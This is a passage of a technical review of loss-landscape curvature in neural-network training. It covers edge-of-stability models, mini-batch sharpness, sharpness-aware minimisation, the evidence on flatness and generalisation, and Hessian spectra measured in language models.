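For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow diverged from it once the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations when three eigenvalues were at the edge of stability. It was less accurate at large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and errors built up more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow comes from these comparisons.

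The same method showed that the swings in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, have two effects. They raise p, which shortens the steps, and they push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where longer steps are possible. Adaptive methods therefore have some tendency towards flatness, though they lack gradient descent's hard limit on raw sharpness.

### Edge flow and rod flow

On the toy loss, the central flow holds y at exactly 200 and misses the cycle between 198 and 202. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, proposed a model that keeps the cycle. It has one equation for the centre of the swings, one for their direction and one for their size:

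dx/dt = (λ₁ − 2/η)x

Here, each step of gradient descent advances time by η. Because x takes time to grow, the sharpness overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it, as in real training. Each simulation step takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent, whereas the central flow requires computing the top eigenvectors and solving an optimisation problem at each step.

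Marion used the model to study the loss spikes that occur as training reaches the edge of stability. In a small network, integrating the motion of the centre in finer steps removed the spike without changing how sharpness was controlled. Keeping x from shrinking too far beforehand also reduced the spike, because the swings then needed less time to grow. Marion suggested adding a little noise along the top eigenvector in large training runs, but nobody had yet tested this at that scale.

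An earlier model, rod flow, treats two consecutive weight vectors as the ends of a rod. It worked once training was at the edge but failed at the transition. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, repaired it and connected it to the central flow. Their starting point is a function of two weight vectors that Litman introduced earlier in 2026:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

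Setting the derivative of A with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is one step of gradient descent from w to w′. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives a step from w′ back to w. The critical points of A are therefore the fixed points of gradient descent and the pairs of points between which it alternates forever.

The new rod flow moves the rod's midpoint downhill on A and its half-length uphill. The old version failed because its rod also included the slow drift of the weights, which is about as large as the swing when the swing begins. Rod flow averages over the flip from one side of the valley to the other, and averaging it again over the longer cycle of growing and shrinking swings gives the central flow. A rod with a single direction can represent several unstable directions because it turns among them over time.

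Regis and Chewi tested the flows on three networks with 30,000 to 157,000 weights. With gradient descent, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the real weights than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on two of the networks, and the central flow was slightly better on the vision transformer. The error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the edge. Regis and Chewi also derived the first central flow for Adam, which held the preconditioned sharpness at 38/η with the settings practitioners use. All of these models cover only full-batch training.

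### Mini-batches

With SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss usually stays below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed that batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, averaged over mini-batches. In their experiments, it rose to 2/η and hovered there.

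The limit has a simple meaning. If a mini-batch has gradient g and its loss has curvature h along g, a step changes the loss on that batch by about

−η|g|² + ½η²h|g|²

which is zero when h = 2/η. At the limit, a typical step is thus so long that it overshoots the valley of its own mini-batch and lands at the same height on the other side.

An example with two weights, a and b, shows why the full loss can be flatter under SGD. Suppose half of the mini-batches have the loss 100a² and the other half 100b². Each loss has a curvature of 200 along its own gradient, so SGD is unstable above a learning rate of 0.01. The full loss is their average, 50a² + 50b². Its sharpness is only 100, so full-batch gradient descent would be stable up to 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD is therefore at its stability limit even though the full loss has half the sharpness that full-batch training would allow.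 The gap narrows with larger batches because each batch resembles the whole data set more closely.

This explains why Keskar and colleagues found flatter solutions with small batches, without requiring noise to push the weights over barriers. Cohen and colleagues had already seen a related effect in SGD. SGD's updates sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expected training loss, while a smaller step or a larger batch at the same point would have lowered it consistently.

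### Sharpness as a trace of the learning rate

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows most clearly that the optimiser sets the sharpness. They trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness settled at 200, and after 6,000 steps they cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300. They used the same network, data and loss throughout.

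At the edge of stability, a network trained with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.02 has a sharpness near 100, and one trained at 0.01 has a sharpness near 200, almost regardless of architecture. If the first does better on new data, the difference could come from flatness or from any other effect of the learning rate. For instance, Jiang and colleagues' best sharpness measure did well at ranking networks that differed in learning rate, where sharpness would be expected to reflect the training settings. Part of the agreement that Noci and colleagues found between networks of different widths follows from training them at the same learning rate up to the same limit.

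The learning rate does not fully determine sharpness. A network on an easy task may never reach the edge of stability, and late in training with cross-entropy the sharpness can fall well below it. Under Adam, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, so the raw sharpness can differ between networks. The schedule matters too, because a network measured just after a learning rate cut will look flatter than the same network a few thousand steps later.

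## 2020–2026: training for flatness and testing whether it explains generalisation

Because the learning rate largely determines sharpness, comparing networks trained at different learning rates cannot show whether flatness itself improves predictions. A more direct test is to train networks with a method that favours flat regions and check whether they do better on new data.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

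Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the loss at a point with the highest loss within a distance ρ of it. Finding that highest loss exactly would take a search at every step. Their method, SAM, relies instead on the fact that the loss nearby rises fastest along the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient g of the mini-batch loss at the current weights w.
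2. Move uphill by a fixed distance, to w + ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step with this second gradient.

Each update requires two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update. A radius ρ of 0.05 worked well as a default.

Near the floor of a valley, SAM's uphill step goes up the steep wall. The gradient at the end of that step contains a term of about ½ρ²∇λ₁, the same term that lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability. SAM therefore pushes towards lower sharpness at any learning rate.

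For example, the two-weight network with output uv and target 1 fits its example at u = 2 and v = ½, with a sharpness of 4.25. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − v² at 3.75, so the sharpness doesn't change. Each SAM step multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − 2ηρ². With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the difference halves in about 14,000 steps, and the weights drift towards u = v = 1, where the sharpness is 2. The network computes the same function at both points, so the flatter solution here does no better on new data.

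Foret and colleagues expected a gain in real networks because of a bound related to PAC-Bayes. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within ρ, plus a term that grows with |w|²/ρ². They then tested SAM on image classifiers, giving SGD up to twice as many passes through the data and keeping its better score. These are test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs:

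| Network and training | CIFAR-10: SGD / SAM | CIFAR-100: SGD / SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic augmentation, 200 passes | 3.5 / 2.7 | 18.8 / 16.5 |
| WideResNet, stronger augmentation, 1,800 passes | 2.2 / 1.6 | 16.1 / 12.8 |
| Shake-Shake, basic augmentation | 2.7 / 2.3 | 17.0 / 15.1 |
| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 4.0 / 2.7 | 19.7 / 14.6 |

Two findings do not fit the simple explanation that SAM works by lowering the sharpness of the training loss. SAM did better when each processor computed its own uphill step from its share of the batch, which lowers the sharpness of small-batch losses rather than of the full loss. Results also got worse when Foret and colleagues restored the second-order terms they had dropped to save computation.

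SAM still helps on images. In *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2026), a WideResNet reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with SGD, 83.6 with SAM and between 82.8 and 83.7 with SAM's newer variants. All methods made the same number of passes over the data, so SGD used half as much computation as SAM.

*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that SAM is ineffective for language models, because training can lower the sharpness by changing the output scores without making the function simpler. A modified method, Functional-SAM, restored the benefit at several model sizes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a short SAM phase in the training of OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, made the model forget less after fine-tuning and after compression to 4 bits per weight.

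### Equally flat networks that predict differently

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a problem where they could work out the flattest solutions. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They used squared loss and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They asked whether, among networks that fit the training examples exactly, those with the smallest trace also do well on new inputs.

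The answer depends on whether the hidden units have biases. The inputs are the corners of a cube, and a unit with a bias can be active on only one corner. A network can then give each training example its own unit and output zero on every unseen input, without learning the rule.

This network is still as flat as any exact fit can be. At an exact fit, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. A unit with activation h and output weight a contributes h² + a²(d + 1) on an example where it is active, and this is at least 2√(d + 1)·|a|h. The units' contributions to the output must sum to 1 or −1, so the trace is at least 2√(d + 1), or 11.1 for d = 30. With suitably scaled weights, the memorising network reaches this minimum, and so does a network that has learned the rule with one unit for each combination of the first two inputs.

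A unit without a bias is active on about half of all corners, so it cannot be active on only one. Wen and colleagues proved that, without biases, every flattest exact fit generalises, with error that shrinks roughly as d/n for n examples. They cite an earlier result that a network with a fixed tangent kernel needs at least about d² examples for the same task.

They also trained the networks with SAM, using one example per batch. It found solutions that generalise in the networks without biases, but not in those with biases. In a third kind of network, with a simplified layer normalisation that divides the vector of hidden activations by its length, some of the flattest solutions memorise, yet SAM still found ones that generalise. Flatness cannot explain that success, because solutions that memorise can be as flat as those that generalise.

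### When researchers pool the models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, examined whether flatness predicts test error in larger and newer networks. They used adaptive sharpness, the rise in loss when each weight moves by up to a small fraction of its own size. This measure avoids the rescaling objection. Their main version took the largest such rise on batches of 256 examples. They compared networks only with others that had the same architecture and training data.

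| Networks | What differed between them | Sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | No relation, or flatter networks did worse |
| 72 CLIP image models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | No useful relation on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on shifted versions of it |
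| 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | Strong within groups with the same augmentation; 0.30 and −0.36 pooled, for two versions of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | As low as −0.68 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison included only networks with a training error of at most 1 per cent, so poor fit to the training data does not explain the result. The BERT models' errors on one special test ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, and sharpness predicted almost none of that variation.

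The learning rate accounts for some of the reversals. Within groups of similar networks, a higher learning rate gave lower adaptive sharpness. A high rate often lowers the error when training a ResNet from scratch, but when fine-tuning CLIP it damages features that the model learned from a much larger data set, so the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that the right measure depends on the task. In their model, the output is a linear function of the inputs xᵢ with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably scaled perturbations, the average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A network with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has sharpness 1 by both measures, while one with (½, ½, ½, ½) has average-case sharpness 2 and worst-case sharpness ½. Which network is flatter therefore depends on the measure.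 If the true rule uses only a few inputs, the average-case measure is the better guide to test loss, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.8 across 200 such networks.

### Sharper and better

Regularisation can also reverse the relation between flatness and generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet, VGG and vision-transformer networks with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM, using matched random seeds. Two of their three measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, do not change when the layers are rescaled. The regularised networks were often sharper than the unregularised ones, yet they predicted better and gave more reliable probabilities. Even SAM frequently led to sharper solutions by these measures. Among the unregularised networks, the flatter ones still tended to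 have smaller generalisation gaps.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that a sharper solution can reflect a more complex learned function, but confidence may be a simpler explanation for the sharpness. Under cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as predictions become more confident. Augmentation makes the training data harder to fit, so a network trained with it may be less confident and therefore sharper, however complex its function is.

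Data can have a similar effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* gives a counterexample in which flatness is the volume of weight space around a solution where the training loss stays below a threshold, estimated from 500 random directions. When the loss was measured on 60 handwritten digits, a network trained on only those 60 had a much larger low-loss region than one trained on all 60,000. The network trained on 60 digits had a test accuracy of 67.5 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the one trained on the full set.

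This does not contradict the evidence from SAM. On a fixed data set, the same experiments found that SAM and small batches led to larger regions and better accuracy. Flatness was some guide to which training method worked better on the same examples, but not when comparing solutions trained on different amounts of data. Sharpness does not guarantee accuracy either, since adding wrongly labelled examples also led to much smaller regions, and those networks generalised poorly.

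### Theorems with different assumptions

Theorists have also reached opposite conclusions. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flat minima can fail even when the loss is convex. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that they can fail under logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. In June 2026, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, published a proof that the flattest solutions generalise for certain two-layer networks. The assumptions differ in almost every respect:

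| Result | Loss | Network and data | Measure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Squared | Two layers, rectified, no biases; inputs of ±1 | Trace of the Hessian | Every flattest exact fit generalises |
| Wen and colleagues | Squared | The same, with biases | Trace of the Hessian | Some flattest exact fits memorise |
| Schliserman and colleagues | Convex and smooth | No network; more than 2ⁿ weights for n examples | Radius within which the loss stays at its minimum | A flat minimum can fail where a sharp one succeeds |
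| Qiao and Wang | Logistic | Two layers, rectified, one input number | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Arbitrarily flat networks can overfit |
| Vardhan and colleagues | Squared | Two layers, rectified or similar; Gaussian inputs, almost no noise | Trace of the Hessian | The flattest exact fits generalise |

The choice of loss explains the result of Qiao and Wang. They took n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels and built a network that outputs γ or −γ at each input, matching the sign of its label. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), up to a constant factor. For 100 examples this expression is 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20, so the loss flattens as the network becomes more confident, even if it has memorised noise. This cannot happen with squared loss, because its second derivative with respect to the output is always 1. Earlier work had shown that, for the same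 kind of network and noisy labels, every exact fit under squared loss is sharp.

Flatness can still help explain generalisation under logistic loss. Qiao and Wang proved that if a flat network already does fairly well on new data, it is close to optimal between the leftmost and rightmost inputs where the outcome is uncertain. They also bounded the generalisation gap for networks with small weights.

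The convex counterexample relies on training data that can leave a weight unconstrained. In its simplest form, each of the n training examples is a random string of zeros and ones with 2ⁿ positions. Each position has a weight, which adds to the loss only on examples that have a one there. With 10 examples there are 1,024 positions, and the chance that at least one of them holds a zero in every example is about 63 per cent. The training loss is then flat along that position's weight, however large it becomes, but the weight adds to the loss on half of all new examples. Schliserman and colleagues modified this loss so that it stays at zero within a ball around the origin. The sharp minimum that generalises perfectly lies on the edge of that ball.

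Schliserman and colleagues also proved that SAM can end at a solution with a large loss on new data in such problems, where ordinary gradient descent does as well as possible. SAM always moves uphill by the full radius, so even a tiny gradient can move it some distance along a poorly determined direction. The proof requires a number of weights exponential in the number of examples and a perturbation radius larger than the flat region, and they stress that it is a worst case. Their problem also has flat minima that generalise well, so the result rules out a general guarantee but does not show that flatness is usually useless.

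Vardhan and colleagues began from the rescaling objection. Rescaling a rectified unit multiplies its hidden weight vector, here of length 1, by α and divides its output weight a by α. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the unit then adds on average ½(α² + d·a²/α²) to the trace of the Hessian. This is never less than √d·|a|, so rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat. A network whose hidden weights point in the wrong directions needs larger output weights to fit the labels, and Vardhan and colleagues showed that, for rectified units, its trace is at least about √n times the minimum.

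The main theorem shows that an exact fit generalises if every output weight is close to the smallest possible size, which is provably equivalent to having a trace of the smallest order. The theorem requires labels with almost no noise. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 hidden units and labels of size about 1, the standard deviation of the noise must be below roughly 0.0007, up to a constant factor.

The equivalence depends on replacing each unit's average over the training examples with its expected value. This is safe if the hidden weights do not depend on those examples, as in the experiments of Vardhan and colleagues, where they were random, but it can fail otherwise. With no more examples than dimensions, a rectified unit can be active on one Gaussian input and inactive on all the others, even without a bias. A memorising network built from such units has a trace of about 2√d times the average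 size of the labels, the same order as the minimum, and its predictions on new inputs can be arbitrarily bad.

Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Wen and colleagues' counterexample to the counterexample's use of ±1 inputs. The memorising network suggests that it matters more whether the hidden units can adapt to single examples. The theorem is therefore better evidence about networks with small output weights than about every network with a small trace.

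### Is flatness necessary?

Flatness might be necessary for generalisation even if it is not sufficient. Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, looked for evidence of this in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. The delay lets researchers see which properties appear along with generalisation. Their measure, relative flatness, combines the loss curvature at the last layer with the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling the layers does not change it.

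Neural collapse (the clustering of each class's features) and relative flatness both appeared around the time networks began to generalise. Encouraging or preventing neural collapse made no difference to performance, but training that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, even on tasks where grokking does not normally occur. Han and colleagues concluded that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

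Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, objected that the training penalty used an upper bound on relative flatness that can change when the network's predictions do not. For example, a two-class classifier might have weights 2 and 0 on a single feature equal to 1. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the predicted probabilities the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. But the sum of squared weights, which is a factor in the bound, rises from 4 to 244. Training that raises this bound can therefore do so partly by growing a component of the weights that has no effect on the predictions.

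Opazo tested 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions but different values of the bound. A single training step with the penalty made the two networks in every pair predict differently. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered test accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after the penalty was removed. Those runs did not consistently show the pattern of grokking. The penalty harms learning, but whether reduced flatness is the cause remains open.

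*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found the opposite during grokking. As a network learned modular arithmetic, its low-loss region shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. Both results can be correct, because the other study measures the last layer's curvature relative to its weights, while this one measures a volume across all the weights. A solution can become flatter by the curvature measure and sharper by the volume measure.

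### A measure of unevenness

Zhang and colleagues argue that the unevenness of the Hessian's spectrum matters more than its size. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, which gives numbers pᵢ that add up to 1, and define Rényi sharpness as

−(1/(1 − α)) ln Σ pᵢ^α

where α is usually 0.5 or 1.5. With α = 0.5, four equal eigenvalues give −1.39, while eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50, which counts as sharper. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by a million changes neither number. The measure therefore ignores layer rescaling, but it also carries no information about the largest stable learning rate.

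The Rényi sharpness of a single layer had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.59 to 0.78 with the gap between training and test loss, across ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimisers and weight decay. The trace had a τ of −0.05, and the best of the older measures had 0.20. The pattern held for other ResNets and for a vision transformer. These are the strongest correlations in the recent literature, but Zhang and colleagues chose the value of α that gave the highest correlation in each case, which inflates the results. They also compared networks within one architecture at a time, and ResNets had already shown strong correlations within groups of similar networks in 2023.

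Bounds on the loss on new data support Rényi sharpness as a measure, and they tighten as the Hessian's spectrum becomes more even. One bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1 and an isolated minimum, but real networks have many flat directions. Training to reduce Rényi sharpness has brought only small gains so far. A version of SAM that penalises it, and approximates the Hessian with squared gradients, raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 96.95 to 97.13 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.55 to 83.67 per cent on CIFAR-100.

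## 2023–2026: curvature in language-model training

Most of the measurements so far come from image classifiers that can fit nearly all of their training examples. A language model is also a classifier, because it predicts the next token of a text from a vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of tokens, each of which is a class. It can't fit a large body of text exactly, because many different words could follow the same passage. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million weights whose loss approached about 2.5, so the correct token typically got a probability of about 8 per cent. Guessing evenly among their 8,192 tokens would give a loss of 9.0.

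Because the errors stay large, the residual part S of the Hessian need not vanish late in training. The counting argument that guaranteed flat directions in image networks also doesn't guarantee them here. With ten million tokens and 8,192 possible answers for each, the argument's upper limit on curved directions in the Gauss–Newton part G is about 80 billion, nearly 500 times the number of weights.

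Engineers usually train language models with Adam, so the curvature of the preconditioned Hessian limits the learning rate, as it does in the smaller networks trained with Adam.

### Power laws

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, reported that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law, a more regular pattern than a bulk with a few outliers. The eigenvalue at rank i, counting from the largest, was proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the eigenvalue at rank 10,000 is a tenth of the one at rank 1,000. Such a spectrum has no natural boundary between curved and flat directions. They borrowed the idea from the study of proteins, whose spectra have a similar form, and explained the power law with a maximum-entropy argument.

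Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extended the finding to language models. They reported that the power law can predict how well a language model generalises during training, whereas sharpness measures that often work for convolutional networks become "nearly useless". On ByteDance's research site, they claim only that the prediction works on some occasions. Sharpness may fail here partly because a language model often sees each text only once, so its loss on the next batch is already a loss on new data, which leaves little for sharpness to predict.

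### Ten steps on 120 billion weights

The Hessian-vector products that the Lanczos method needs are awkward to compute for large models. Engineers spread the weights over many processors, and the fast attention code they use typically lacks second derivatives, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoided second derivatives by comparing two ordinary gradients:

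Hz ≈ [∇L(w + εz) − ∇L(w − εz)] / 2ε

If ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. If it is too large, the result includes curvature from farther away. In a model with 160 million weights, the outliers were clear for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

*HessFormer* (2025) had already estimated the leading eigenvalues of a 70-billion-weight model. Granziol and Juarev then studied OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They called the result "only indicative". They ran 10 Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization, on 64-token passages from a small text collection, and did not know the model's training data. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps therefore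 reach only about a hundredth of the largest, which is too coarse to show a power-law tail.

Granziol and Juarev also tested a common approximation of the Hessian that ignores interactions between weights in different layers. On a model with 600 million weights and 28 layers, the approximate Hessian-vector products had a relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the true ones. On a 1.3-billion-weight model that they had fine-tuned to write code, the average cosine similarity was close to zero.

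*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025), by contrast, cites measurements of a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in models such as GPT-2, and attributes the structure largely to the large number of classes. The two findings can both hold because the 2025 paper compares the sizes of diagonal and off-diagonal blocks, whereas a Hessian-vector product adds up the effects of 27 other layers. Off-diagonal blocks about half as large as the diagonal ones would produce an error of 0.94.

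### A spectrum resolved into its tail

Meterez and colleagues measured a much smaller model in far more detail. They trained on 3 billion tokens of web text in batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. They kept the vocabulary small so that the input and output layers held about 10 per cent of the weights, as in many larger models. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and kept every vector perpendicular to the rest, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 graphics processors. By the same rule of thumb, this resolves eigenvalues over a million times smaller than the largest.

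With batch sizes of 1 and 64, the preconditioned spectrum has a head and a tail that meet near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors in the head lie mostly in the output layer, which turns the model's internal features into one score per token. The head resembles the ten outliers of a ten-class classifier, and Meterez and colleagues relate it to neural collapse.

The head disappears at a batch size of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues suggest that when batches are large, Adam divides the output layer's steps by close to the curvature, which removes the head. With small batches, noise dominates the gradients, so Adam divides only by the square root of the curvature. Curvatures of 100 and 1 would then become 10 and 1 instead of both becoming 1.

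The tail exponent α is about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for the full Hessian, at all three batch sizes and with or without preconditioning. The tail eigenvectors are spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. Meterez and colleagues call the tail universal, but they tested one architecture, one model size and one optimiser. Their comparison covers ranks from 100,000 to 10 million, which is at most 6 per cent of the directions in weight space.

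An exponent below 1 means the tail holds much of the total curvature. At 0.65, the eigenvalues from rank 1 million to 10 million add up to more than twice the sum of those from 100,000 to 1 million, although each is smaller. The exponent is also close to the α of 0.59 that corresponds to an older result, the density |λ|^(−2.7) that Papyan found for S in an image network.

The preconditioned Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, about as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the matrices that feed each layer's hidden units. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is hidden units that almost never switch on. The weights of such a unit get almost no gradient, so Adam's estimate of their typical gradient size shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it inflates any remaining curvature.

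### How long a quadratic stays accurate

To test whether curvature at one point predicts later training, Meterez and colleagues saved the weights after every 10 per cent of a run. From each saved point they trained for another 10 per cent on a simplified loss, keeping the original run's optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. They then put the resulting weights back into the real network and measured its loss.

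They used two simplified models. The linearised model replaces the network with its first-order expansion, as in the tangent-kernel limit, but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The quadratic model also expands the loss to second order, with G as its curvature. It leaves out S because negative curvature would let the quadratic loss fall without limit. The table gives the share of the whole run, up to 10 per cent, over which each model predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth.

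| Batch size and model | From 20% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, linearised | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1, quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64, linearised | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64, quadratic | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024, linearised | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024, quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

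Early in training, both simplified models stopped tracking the real run almost immediately. Late in training, they could stay accurate for the next tenth of the run, partly because the schedule had lowered the learning rate to about an eighth of its peak by the 90 per cent mark, so the weights moved less. With a constant learning rate and averaged weights, they tracked the real run very poorly.

Meterez and colleagues also measured how much loss training could still remove along each eigenvector. For the preconditioned G, this amount falls slowly, as the eigenvector's rank to a power between −0.1 and −0.2. If that law held over the first 10 million directions, the sharpest 100,000 would account for about 2 per cent of the removable loss. Most of what remains to be learned lies in directions of low curvature, as in the image networks where restricting updates to the top subspace stopped progress.

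A quadratic model of the loss can already be used to predict the test loss of large language models. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, model training as noisy descent on a quadratic with infinitely many directions, and fit seven parameters to a given architecture and data set.

### The edge of convexity

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the negative curvature that Meterez and colleagues left out. The study covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. Along a direction of curvature −c, each step on the quadratic approximation of the loss multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, which exceeds 1 for any learning rate η. Halving η therefore only delays divergence, roughly doubling the number of steps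 it takes.

Real training did not diverge. After the warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity, where the landscape is nearly convex but not convex enough for the quadratic model to stay bounded. They found it with every model size, batch size and learning-rate schedule they tried.

A single mini-batch exaggerates the most negative eigenvalue. Suppose half of the mini-batches have curvatures of −1 and 1 along two weights, and the other half have 1 and −1. Each mini-batch has an eigenvalue of −1, but the average curvature is zero along both weights. Cai and colleagues therefore drew a fresh mini-batch for every multiplication to average out this effect.

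Cai and colleagues' limit of a tenth conflicts with the large negative eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found. Mini-batch sampling is unlikely to have exaggerated those eigenvalues, since Meterez and colleagues averaged over 10 million tokens and saw no significant change with 100 million. The conflict more likely comes from the starting vector. Cai and colleagues started from the optimiser's momentum, and their accuracy guarantee requires this vector to have a component along the most negative direction. Weights attached to nearly dead units receive almost no gradient, so the momentum may have only a tiny component along them. The training settings also differed, and nobody has run both methods on the same model.

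### An edge set by noise

To look for the edge of stability in the usual sense, Cai and colleagues added a penalty just strong enough to cancel the negative curvature. They then simulated training on the quadratic model with learning rates near the one used in training. At many points the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, so training was at the edge. After a large cut in the learning rate, training left the edge, and in some runs it never returned. With small batches, simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate they tried, so training was not at the edge.

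Meterez and colleagues disagree about small batches, and one weight is enough to show what is at issue. Suppose that its curvature varies between examples with mean m and variance s². The curvature of a batch of B examples then has variance s²/B. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 minus η times the batch's curvature, so it multiplies the average square of the weight by

(1 − ηm)² + η²s²/B

This is below 1 only if

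η < 2 / (m + s²/(mB))

With m = 1 and s² = 100, the largest stable learning rate is 0.02 for single examples, 0.18 for batches of 10, 1 for batches of 100 and 1.8 for batches of 1,000. Training is unstable with small batches when η/B is too large, and with large batches when η exceeds about 2/m, as in full-batch training. Changing only the learning rate does not show which limit caused the instability.

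Meterez and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, multiplying each by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, with ten random orderings of the data. They ran the quadratic model for 10 per cent of the token budget and counted how many runs diverged. The boundary between stable and unstable runs followed a fixed ratio of learning rate to batch size at batch sizes of 1 and 64, but a fixed learning rate at 1,024. Halving the learning rate always gave a stable run, so the learning rate used in training was never more than twice the boundary value.

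The length of the simulations may explain much of the disagreement. Meterez and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the other group's work, noted that its simulations ran for at most 50 steps. At a batch size of 1, that is about 51,000 tokens, whereas their own runs covered 300 million tokens, or about 293,000 steps. A displacement that grows by 0.01 per cent a step grows by only 0.5 per cent in 50 steps but more than a trillionfold in 293,000. The penalty may also hide slow growth, because it pulls the weights back in every direction.

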